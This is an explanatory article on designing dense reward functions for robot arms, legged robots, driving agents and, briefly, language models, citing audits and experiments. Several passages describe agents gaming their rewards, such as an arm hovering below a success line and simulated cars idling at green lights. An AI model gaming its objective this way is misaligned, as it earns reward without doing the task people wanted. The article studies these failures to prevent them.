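# What Hand-Written Dense Rewards in Robotics Teach About Specifying Objectives

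## Dense rewards and why robot engineers write them by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for what happens, and changes its behaviour to increase them. Engineers use it to make legged robots walk, robot arms handle objects and simulated cars race, and companies use it to train language models. Somebody has to decide where the scores come from, and in robotics they usually come from a formula that an engineer writes by hand.

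Most researchers never have to write a reward. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they mostly report results on established benchmarks, which already include one. Anyone who applies reinforcement learning to a new real task has to supply a reward, and the choice can decide whether the project works.

### An arm and a cube

SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, uses one short program to set up a task in which a robot arm must lift a cube off a table. The arm has seven joints and two fingers, and the cube is 4 cm on a side. The arm succeeds once the cube is more than 2 cm above its resting place.

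The state is the situation at one instant. Here it consists of the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of the cube, and the offset between cube and hand. An action is what the arm does next, given as a target speed for each joint and a turning force for each finger. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action the environment returns a single number, the reward. Together, the states, actions, rewards and chances of moving from one state to another form a Markov decision process.

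One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 fifty steps from now adds about 0.6 to the return, and the same reward five hundred steps from now adds less than 0.01. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

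Training starts from a network with random weights, so at first the arm only twitches. A typical algorithm, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), runs many episodes and compares each return with its prediction. It then makes the actions that preceded better-than-predicted returns more likely and the others less likely. This works only if some attempts score better than others.

### Why a reward for success alone fails

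The obvious reward for the cube task is 1 if the arm lifts the cube and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward describes the engineer's goal well, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves at random, so it would have to bring its hand to the cube, open its fingers around it, close them and rise, all by chance. This almost never happens, so nearly every episode returns 0. An attempt that ends a centimetre from the cube scores the same as one that ends far away, which gives the algorithm no basis for reinforcing the closer attempt.

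*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse and dense rewards on four tasks for a simulated arm, including placing a banana on a box, with only the reward changed between runs of each task. The sparse reward was 1 for success at the final step. The dense reward rose as the arm approached, grasped, lifted, transported and released the object. To make learning easier, a quarter of the training attempts under both rewards began with the object already in the gripper. After three million steps, the arm trained with the sparse reward still could not reach the object from an ordinary start in any of the four tasks. The arm trained with the dense reward reached it in all four, and it lifted the banana and held it up in 119 of 128 trials.

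It never finished a task under either reward, though, and in the other three it stopped before grasping. Policies that imitated 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task, some of them deliberately perturbed, succeeded 91% of the time. So a dense reward gets an arm further into the task but doesn't guarantee that it finishes. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) also reports that PPO often learns nothing useful from simplified, sparse rewards within a practical amount of training.

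Sparse rewards work for a robot that already succeeds occasionally. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements and improves with practice. The reward requires only a success or failure label for each episode. It is −1 for every step before the end, then 0 if the episode succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. A second network learns from those labels to predict how many steps remain until success, which requires some successful episodes to learn from. Because this prediction changes throughout an episode, it provides a dense training signal that is learned from data rather than written by hand.

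In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weaker models of the same kind fail most attempts, so whole batches score zero and training makes little progress. The paper's remedy is to relabel failures as successes at what the robot did instead. For example, if a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts the tape in, the attempt counts as a success at "put the tape in the bowl".

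### The dense reward as a weighted sum

A robot that starts from nothing needs feedback before its first success, and an engineer can supply it by scoring the stages on the way. For the cube the formula is a weighted sum of four reward terms:

r = w₁ · reach + w₂ · grasp + w₃ · lift + w₄ · hold

One example is ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the program file for a task in a library of simulated manipulation problems. The arm must carry a cube to a target point up to 30 cm above the table and keep still. The reward has four terms, each with a weight of 1.

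| Term | Measurement | When it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | 1 − tanh(5 × distance from hand to cube, in metres) | always |
| Grasp | 1 if the fingers hold the cube, otherwise 0 | always |
| Lift | 1 − tanh(5 × distance from cube to target, in metres) | while the fingers hold the cube |
| Hold | 1 − tanh(5 × overall joint speed) | while the cube is at the target |

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each of these terms grows as the distance or speed shrinks. A hand 30 cm from the cube earns about 0.09 per step, at 10 cm it earns 0.54, and at 2 cm it earns 0.90. An attempt that gets close to the cube now scores higher than one that moves the hand elsewhere, so training can start. The conditions in the last column matter as much as the formulas. The lift term counts only during a grasp, so the arm can't earn it by batting the cube towards the target. When the arm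 succeeds, a flat 5 replaces the sum, which is more than the four terms can add up to.

Robot engineers can write a dense reward by hand because they can read every quantity in it from a simulator, exactly and effortlessly, millions of times over. They also know roughly how a cube gets lifted, but they don't know the right numbers to put in the reward. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* gives approaching the cube a weight of 1.5 and lifting it a weight of 30, with another 10 and 20 for coarse and fine tracking of the target. *FOCUS* (2026) gives reaching 10 and grasping 8. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), the arm earns up to 1 while reaching, 1 for a grasp and 2.25 for a lift. The formulas behind the weights also differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the task of lifting a cube doesn't determine any of them. A note in the SAPIEN tutorial describes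 such definitions as "usually heuristically designed".

### The training reward and the true metric

Once the engineer has added terms for reaching and grasping, the robot's behaviour is measured by both the training reward, which the algorithm maximises, and the true metric, which the engineer uses to judge the finished robot. ManiSkill keeps them in separate functions. An attempt succeeds if the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target and the arm is nearly still, whether or not the fingers hold anything. Some targets lie close to the table top, so an arm that nudged the cube there with a closed gripper and stopped would pass, even though it had earned no reward for grasping or lifting.

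More worryingly, the training reward can also be high when the robot never succeeds. The SAPIEN program adds a bonus of 100 when the cube passes the 2 cm line, and then the episode ends. Just below the line, the lifting term alone is worth almost 1 per step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, holding the cube there forever earns close to 100 from that term, and the reaching term adds more, so hovering earns more than finishing. An engineer who notices this problem can remove it with a short time limit or a larger bonus.

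Something similar happened in an experiment in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024). A language model wrote the reward for raising a cube by 20 cm. The trained arm appeared to grasp the cube reliably but stopped there and never lifted it, so its success rate was 0%. The revision made the lifting reward proportional to the height achieved.

Reward hacking means earning high training reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the designer's position as a trade-off. A plain success flag is faithful to the goal and often too sparse to learn from, while added guidance speeds up learning and may pull the behaviour away from the goal. (One family of added terms, built from potential functions, provably avoids that pull.)

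### The reward design problem

If the training reward may differ from the true metric, what makes a training reward good? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a precise answer. Fix a learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness function F, which plays the part of the true metric. Let the agent learn under each candidate reward. The optimal reward is the one under which it achieves the highest expected fitness. In the simplest form:

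r* = argmax F(π_r), over all candidate rewards r

where π_r is the policy that comes out of training on r. Later work, including *STRIDE* (2025) and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), scores the trained result in this way. The 2009 definition is broader, since F there scores the agent's entire history, including its clumsy early stages.

The fitness function itself is not always the best reward. Singh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many beat every reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Results peaked at a penalty of 0.04,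 in a narrow range, and some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent drank and neglected to eat.

In their other experiment the food was inside boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward in that version favoured opening boxes from the start, so an agent trained on it practised during the first half of its life and already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

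So a good training reward can contain terms that the designer does not value for their own sake, such as the reach term in the cube formula. The best reward also depends on the learner, so a formula that suits one algorithm and one amount of practice may be wrong for another.

The definition doesn't provide a method for finding r*. Testing each candidate requires a training run, and Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* lists about six hours for a lifting arm, with 512 simulated copies of the scene on one graphics card. Run one after another, 3,240 candidates would take more than two years. Engineers try a handful and use judgement for the rest.

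### Rewards for language models

No simulator reports how far a draft answer is from being helpful, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. A neural network, the learned reward model, gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that the judge picks A:

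P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the model by collecting many judges' choices between answers and adjusting the network to minimise the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The fitted network can then score answers that no judge has read. The language model takes the place of the arm's policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next fragment of text, and its reward is the score of the finished answer.

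For mathematics or programming, the reward model can be replaced by a verifier, a program or model that checks whether the final result is correct. It usually returns 1 or 0, which causes the same problem as with the cube. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with an exact verifier on a task beyond the model's ability. The training method learned by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Every attempt failed, so the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps and the method had no differences to learn from.

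Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried four methods of training a small language model on a path-finding puzzle it had never solved. Two of the methods used process rewards, which score intermediate steps, but they based each step's score on how often attempts continuing from that point succeeded. None did, so these dense rewards were also zero. When a stronger model generated the continuations, the scores were no longer zero, but the small model still did not learn. Mixing in easier puzzles of the right kind did work. A robot's reach term does not depend on success in this way, because a distance can be measured even if the robot has never lifted the cube.

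Robot engineers have spent decades writing reward formulas like the one for the cube, watching the resulting behavior, and rewriting the formulas. How much of what they learned applies to anyone who has to state an objective, including people who train language agents, and how much is useful only to someone who can simulate the task and measure physical distances in it?

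## Stating the objective and testing it before any training

A reward is a formula, so an engineer can calculate its value for a success, a failure or doing nothing before the robot moves. These calculations are short and can expose flaws that might otherwise appear only after days of training. Most of the evidence comes from learned driving, where researchers have checked published rewards this way.

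### Rewarding results and not methods

Textbooks advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the agent. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cleaning agent that is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. It can raise its score by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and cleaning it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor, which is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. Sutton and Barto give the same advice in their standard text on reinforcement learning, and add that hints about good behaviour belong in the agent's starting policy or its starting predictions of return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, summarize the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

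Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid quickly. If it gets −1 per step until it arrives, its return is minus the travel time, which is what the designer cares about. A reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step gives the agent more guidance along the way, but it can then collect more by stepping forward and back forever than by reaching the goal.

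Designers depart from the advice because results come late. Most of a drive's value comes at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that produced it. Early driving experiments used simple rewards, such as forward speed with the episode ending at any infraction. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that these worked only on roads without other traffic, so later designers added terms for speed, lane position, heading and comfort. An agent can also learn faster from one reward than from another with the same best behaviour. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby and Zhou (2022) found that small agents learned faster from a penalty on each step than from a reward at the goal. The thirst penalty of Singh and colleagues is another exception to the advice.

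Jaeger and colleagues tested whether driving still needs the extra terms. Their reward is the percentage of the route the car completes at each step, reduced while the car breaks a softer rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode. This reward is dense, but it measures a result. They compared it with a popular reward called Roach, which adds up scores for being near a desired speed, position and heading. When each training update used 256 samples of driving, Roach reached a driving score of 34 out of 100 and the simple reward reached 21. With 1,024 samples per update, the simple reward reached 38 and Roach fell to 2, because on many routes the car had learned to stand still, which scored well for position and heading. With 300 million samples in total, the simple reward reached 64. Guidance on method seems to help most when training is small and can become an obstacle when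 it is large.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks for reward functions. They treat failing any of the first four as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four as a warning.

| Check | Example of a failure in driving |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | A term pays for staying in the centre of the lane, with no argument that this is harmless |
| Preference order | A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked |
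| Indifference point | Driving scores higher than parking even if four trips in ten end in a crash |
| Learnable loophole | The car circles to collect the same progress reward again and again |
| Missing attribute | Nothing measures passenger comfort, so the car brakes and accelerates hard |
| Redundant attribute | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same dent |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until one algorithm drives well |
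| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor or the conditions that end an episode |

They then applied the checks to 19 papers. Thirteen were the only papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and the other six came from respected venues closer to the car industry. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for details, since only one paper fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions. For eight of the papers, the authors explained how they chose the reward. All eight rewards came from trial and error, which can fit a reward too closely to one algorithm.

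The audit classified 13 of the 19 rewards as containing shaping. They rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, or penalised changing lanes or steering anything but straight. The behaviour each one encourages is usually good but sometimes bad. A penalty for changing lanes also falls on a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Likewise, a score for staying in the centre of the lane can go up while everything that matters gets worse. Fuel use also conflicts with safety at times, but both matter in themselves, so if the weights are right, trading one against the other makes the drive better overall.

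The classification takes some judgement. For example, the audit left as doubtful a reward that favoured the right-hand lane, where some US states require drivers to keep. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed any guarantee that it was harmless, or separated the shaping from the objective. Knox recommends writing them as separate functions, so that the designer can plot both returns during training and notice if the shaped return rises while the true return doesn't.

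The loophole check needs a trained agent. The designer takes a recorded drive that contains odd behaviour, edits the behaviour out and calculates the return of both versions. If the odd version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Jaeger and colleagues found one in the Roach reward, which gives a car the maximum speed reward for standing still at a red light. Some of their cars learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. The 2021 audit found no loophole as blatant, perhaps because designers who work by trial and error notice such behaviour and adjust the reward to remove it.

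### A crash halfway or a parked car

To check a reward function's preference order, the designer picks two outcomes, one of which everybody agrees is better, and calculates the return of each. The better outcome should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway there with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

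One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, so wrecking the car cancels only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Over a 1 km route, the crash scored about 501 points and the parked car 0. In another paper, the problem was a penalty for missing the target speed. The parked car missed it at every step and scored −3,711, while the crash scored 175.

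These results need some care because one of the seven papers was about a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. All seven rewards also gave a completed trip the highest return of the three outcomes, so a flawless driver would have no reason to crash. The wrong order matters when the driver makes mistakes or when waiting is the only safe choice.

### Indifference points

A reward can put the three outcomes in the right order and still favour dangerous driving. Suppose a full trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 minus a penalty C, and parking earns 0. With C = 4, the crash earns 1 and beats parking. With C = 20, the crash earns −15, and the order is correct. But now take a car that completes 60% of its trips and crashes on the other 40%:

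0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0

That is exactly what parking earns, and with any lower crash rate, driving scores higher. A mixture of success and failure that is worth the same as a safe default is called an indifference point. In this example, driving and parking tie at a crash rate of

q = 10 / (C + 5)

so a limit of one crash per 100 trips needs C = 995, and a limit of one per 100,000 needs C = 999,995.

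The 5 points for half a trip are questionable. Knox and colleagues would rather use a taxi service that cancels half its rides than one that always drops them halfway, although the average progress is the same. Without those points, a crash would earn −C, so any penalty would put it below parking. With C = 20, though, the crash rate at which driving and parking tie would only fall from 40% to 33%.

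Only two of the nine rewards in the audit passed the first test and so had an indifference point to calculate. One was for crossing junctions. It paid 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step, and waiting out the 20-second limit cost 1 point in total. Crossing scored higher than waiting unless more than about one attempt in six ended in a crash. The strictest reward of the nine had a collision penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed. It reached its indifference point at one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres, or about one per kilometre. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for that crash, but the formula gives about −2,342, and the published result follows from the larger figure.)

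For comparison, the audit estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old crashes in the United States by multiplying that age group's police-reported crashes per kilometre by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. The US lets sober teenagers drive and bans drunk driving, so the crash rate the country tolerates should lie between the sober and drunk teenagers' rates. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher by driving than by parking.

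The estimates are rough because police reports miss many minor crashes, and Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds, as well as a 1 km trip where a paper gave too little information. Very short trips also make the distance between crashes look small. But even if the trips in both papers had been 1 km long with the same returns, the indifference points would have been one crash every 6 km and every 26 km, compared with roughly every 2,000 km for the drunk teenager.

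They also left out discounting, reasoning that a task with a definite end doesn't need it, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would not fix a reward function that gives steady credit for progress, because that credit comes before the crash and is discounted less than the crash penalty.

The indifference point can move even if the collision penalty stays the same. The junction paper allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at the harder junctions, where something blocked the car's view. Waiting out the longer limit loses 3 points instead of 1, so with everything else unchanged, the crash rate at which crossing and waiting score equally rises from about 17% to 35%. The longer limit therefore makes more dangerous driving worthwhile.

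### What a very large penalty does to training

Penalizing a crash by a million when a trip earns 10 is roughly in line with real valuations, though it may look absurd. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, one death outweighs more than a million trips worth $10 each.

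An untrained car crashes constantly. If half its trips end in a crash and C is about a million, its average return is about −500,000. Parking earns 0, so training teaches the car to park. This is the main objection to realistic penalties, and Knox and colleagues accept that it can happen. They reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or can temporarily use a smaller penalty to guide training. In the worked example, a car that crashes on half its trips does better by driving than by parking only if C is below 15. Once it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100, C can rise to 995, and so on up to the true value. The written objective stays the same throughout, and by the end of training the car is learning from it directly. A penalty chosen for an untrained car and never raised would be far too low for the trained one. Knox and colleagues did not test this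 schedule and left that to others.

Even a good driver learns slowly from such a penalty. Suppose the car crashes once per 100,000 trips and the algorithm updates it after every 10,000. About nine updates in ten contain no crash and have an average return of 10, while an update with one crash averages −90. The algorithm therefore gets no information about crashes for long stretches, then makes a large correction because of a single crash. The network that predicts returns also has to cover a range from about −1,000,000 to 10. Some algorithms avoid such ranges by clipping every reward to fixed limits such as −1 and 1. Knox warns that clipping to those limits would make a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

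Experiments support part of the objection. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else barely moved. That reward gave no points for progress, so parking scored the same as perfect driving, and a smaller penalty would not have helped. Another reward in the comparison gave points for driving but also had heavy safety penalties, and it often produced comfortable, overcautious driving. Jaeger and colleagues set their crash penalty at 1, against 100 for the whole route, so that a car early in training would not lose points by setting off.

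### Driving rewards since the audit

Later reviews describe much the same habits. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers added their reward terms together and that many left out comfort. Some rewarded speed or distance travelled, which a car can increase while driving away from its destination. The eight checks were the only method they found for validating a reward, and they doubted that anyone could apply them all by hand to something as complex as driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among many other terms, a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car can keep receiving while parked.

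Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 audit on newer papers, but some of them report enough numbers to do the same calculation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. If a crash stops the car from arriving, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked up to a crash rate of 57%. In that simulator, however, cars carry on after a crash, so a car that hits something once and then arrives gets 0.25, which is still more than it would get by staying parked. These agents are for simulated traffic, where the standards of a real road may not apply.

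*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those rewards and penalties, driving scores higher on average than staying parked until 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 63% in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also carries a penalty of 15, so swerving off it to avoid a cyclist does not improve the score. Methods of this kind can limit risk separately from the reward, so the trained car may be much safer than these figures suggest.

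The reward of Jaeger and colleagues also fails the check. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, and parking earns 0. A car halfway along its route might have to choose between waiting forever and taking a gap with a 90% chance of an immediate crash. Taking the gap earns an expected 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1 more points, and waiting earns none. The benchmark can't reveal this flaw, because its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for infractions, so a crash halfway generally scores higher than parking on the benchmark too. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward balances progress and risk correctly.

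Penalties for waiting cause a related problem. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe a car blocked by an obstacle. If every second of waiting is penalized, the total eventually exceeds any fixed crash penalty, and ramming the obstacle scores better than waiting. They removed the penalty for running out of time and added a risk penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles. At junctions without traffic lights, their cars had 21% fewer collisions on average than cars trained on the comparison rewards. A strict reading of the textbooks would rule out the risk penalty, because keeping a distance is a method and not a result. But it gives the car a signal before a crash, which a collision penalty can't do.

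Among the newest papers, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still adds up progress, speed, a lane-centre penalty and a terminal reward. But *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and replaces a stretch's whole score with −5 if the car collides. The car therefore gets no reward for the progress it made just before the crash, which removes one cause of the wrong order.

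Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for writing the objective. For a car, the designer lists what it should do and asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic saves time, and avoiding tolls saves money. The designer then finds a measure for each underlying aim, such as trip duration in seconds. Finding a good measure is harder than it seems. Their example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian scores badly on both.

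To set the weights, they ask a person to choose between pairs of invented trips. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining weight combinations, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. They use the preference check to build the reward, while *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses it to score existing rewards.

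## Choosing and weighting the terms of a robot's reward

A walking robot has a simpler objective than a car. It should move at the speed and in the direction an operator commands, without falling. Yet rewards for walking often have ten or more terms, because a robot can follow its commands and still stamp, shake, drag a leg or overload its motors. Most of the design work goes into choosing and weighting the extra terms that discourage these behaviors.

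### A walking reward, term by term

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They trained about 4,000 simulated copies at once, which took under 20 minutes. The reward has nine terms.

| Term | Measurement | Weight | Purpose |
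| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), for forward and sideways speed | +1 | Walk as commanded |
| Turn tracking | The same formula, for turning speed | +0.5 | Turn as commanded |
| Vertical speed | Square of the body's up-and-down speed | −4 | Stop bouncing |
| Tilting speed | Square of the body's roll and pitch speeds | −0.05 | Stop rocking |
| Joint motion | Squares of joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 | Smooth the movement |
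| Torque | Squares of the joints' turning forces | −0.00002 | Reduce effort |
| Action rate | Square of the change in the joints' target positions | −0.25 | Stop jitter |
| Collisions | Number of contacts by knees or shanks, or by feet against a vertical surface | −0.001 | Keep the legs clear |
| Foot air time | Seconds a foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +2 | Take longer steps |

The weights apply per second, so a robot that follows its commands exactly receives a reward of 1.5 per second from the first two terms. The episode ends if the robot's body touches the ground.

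The weights don't rank the terms by importance, because the measurements have different units and sizes. The torque weight is tiny, but when every joint exerts 40 newton-metres the penalty is 0.38 a second, more than a third of the reward for perfect velocity tracking. At 10 newton-metres it is only 0.024. The collision weight is negligible, since a knee that scrapes along the ground all the time adds a penalty of only 0.001 a second.

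None of the nine terms describes posture. The tilting term penalises rocking, but no term directly penalises a steady lean or crouch. Rudin and colleagues report that the robot always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or an unreasonably high or low body. They adjusted the weights until these faults disappeared.

Menlo's *Reward Design*, a guide to training the legs of a humanoid robot called Asimov, includes terms that score posture directly. One penalises leaning away from upright, with a weight of −5, and another covers joint angles, with tight tolerances at the ankles because the real ankles can't move far. The robot is also penalised for contact between its own parts (−1) and for ground forces above about 350 newtons, which discourages stomping and protects the hardware. A reward for the time a foot spends in the air (+0.5) discourages shuffling.

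Parts of a reward written for one robot can be reused on others. Rudin and colleagues used their reward unchanged on an older ANYmal and on an ANYmal with an arm that added 20% to its weight. They had to reduce the torque penalty for a robot a quarter as heavy. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

### Why a robot may learn to stand still

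If the operator tells the robot to walk at 0.3 m/s and it stands still, its error is 0.3 m/s, so it receives exp(−0.09/0.25), or 70%, of the velocity-tracking term. It incurs no penalty for bouncing, joint motion or changing its targets, and only a small one for the torque that holds it up. Walking perfectly would add 0.30 a second to the tracking term. If walking adds more than that in penalties, the robot gets more reward by standing still, though the air-time term can shift the balance either way, depending on how long the steps are. At a command of 1 m/s, standing still earns only 2% of the tracking term and walking perfectly adds 0.98 a second, so the same penalties are much less likely to stop the robot from walking.

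Fast commands cause a different problem. An untrained robot can manage a slow shuffle at best, and when the target speed is much higher than that, the formula gives shuffling almost the same reward as standing still.

| Commanded speed | Tracking reward for standing still | Extra reward for moving at 0.1 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1 m/s | 0.02 | 0.02 |
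| 2 m/s | almost 0 | less than 0.000001 |

Slow commands therefore make the first steps easy to learn but give the robot little reason to keep walking, while fast commands give it a strong reason to walk but almost no help with the first steps. Widening the curve helps with the first steps under fast commands but weakens the reason to walk under slow ones. With 1 in place of 0.25, moving at 0.1 m/s under a command of 1 m/s would earn 0.08 more than standing still, up from 0.02, but standing still under a command of 0.3 m/s would earn 91% of the maximum.

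The range of commands used in training matters as much as the weights. If forward and backward commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, a robot that never moves gets 44% of the maximum tracking reward on average. Widening the range to −3 to 3 m/s reduces this to 15%, but makes most commands too fast for a robot to learn from early in training.

Engineers deal with this by using a curriculum, which changes the task during training. Kyle Morgenstein, who trains legged robots at the University of Texas at Austin, described one in a webinar. His colleagues wanted Spot, a four-legged robot, to run at more than 5 m/s. They began with commands of up to 1 m/s and raised the limit to 2, 3 and 4 m/s as the robot improved. Spot eventually ran faster than 5 m/s, while its factory controller reached 1.25 m/s.

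The penalties can follow a curriculum too. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, found that low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural movement and high ones gave a robot that stood still. They multiplied every penalty, except the one for missing the objective, by a factor k. It started at 0.3, and after each training update they raised it to the power 0.997:

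k → k^0.997

The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to follow commands while the penalties for sloppy movement are small, then learns to move well as they grow. The recommended way to choose the starting value is to watch whether the robot stands still during the first hundred updates.

Later designs tie the penalties to the robot's progress instead of the number of updates. *GeCCo* (2025), a controller for legged robots that walk and manipulate objects, starts the penalties at zero and raises them as the robot reaches harder levels. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) raises them as episodes get longer, which means the robot is falling less often. It also sets a fifth of the commands to zero so that the robot learns to stand.

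The shape of the formula also matters near the target. An error of 0.05 m/s lowers the tracking term by only 1%, so removing it barely increases the reward. If the formula used the error instead of its square, exp(−error/0.25), the same error would lower the term by 18%. Morgenstein uses this sharper form for secondary aims such as body height, but warns that a reward made entirely of such terms produces jitter.

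### When falling scores better than walking

Ending the episode when the robot falls saves training time and usually discourages falling, because the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. It discourages falling only if that future reward is positive. Suppose an untrained robot's penalties exceed its rewards by 0.2 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, continuing indefinitely is worth −20 and falling immediately is worth 0, so training teaches the robot to fall.

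NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a guide by a team that trains walking and manipulation policies, describes the warning sign as a drop in episode length to almost nothing. The quick fix is to penalize ending the episode, by more than 20 in this example. But the right penalty changes as the robot improves, and the guide calls it tricky to set. It instead recommends replacing the future reward lost when an episode ends with the training algorithm's own prediction of that reward, so that the robot neither gains nor loses by ending the episode.

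Morgenstein prefers a bonus for every step the robot stays up. A bonus of 0.5 would raise the reward per step from −0.2 to +0.3, so carrying on would earn a total of 30. Elle Miller, a doctoral student who trains robot hands, came to a similar view in *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026). She had set a penalty of 10 for dropping a ball and found that it could hinder learning. She now uses the end of the episode as the only penalty.

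### Reaching, finishing and saving effort

Manipulation rewards usually combine guidance towards the object, a bonus for finishing and sometimes a penalty for effort. Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, tested these parts separately. They trained more than 500 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which is harder to control than most robot arms. The reward was

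r = w₁ · bonus − w₂ · distance − w₃ · effort

In the main task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. With the bonus alone, the green button was the only one it learned to press reliably. With distance alone, it moved to the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it. With effort and the bonus, it didn't move. With only distance and the bonus, it succeeded almost every time.

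Combining distance with the bonus also worked on two other tasks. In one, an arm had to use a joystick to park a toy car, and its reward measured the distances from finger to joystick and from car to parking space. The arm succeeded every time with both distance and the bonus, in 40% of attempts with distance alone, and never with the bonus alone. In the other task, typing, the combination brought the error rate below 10% in two million steps, while an earlier method had needed five million steps and a two-stage curriculum.

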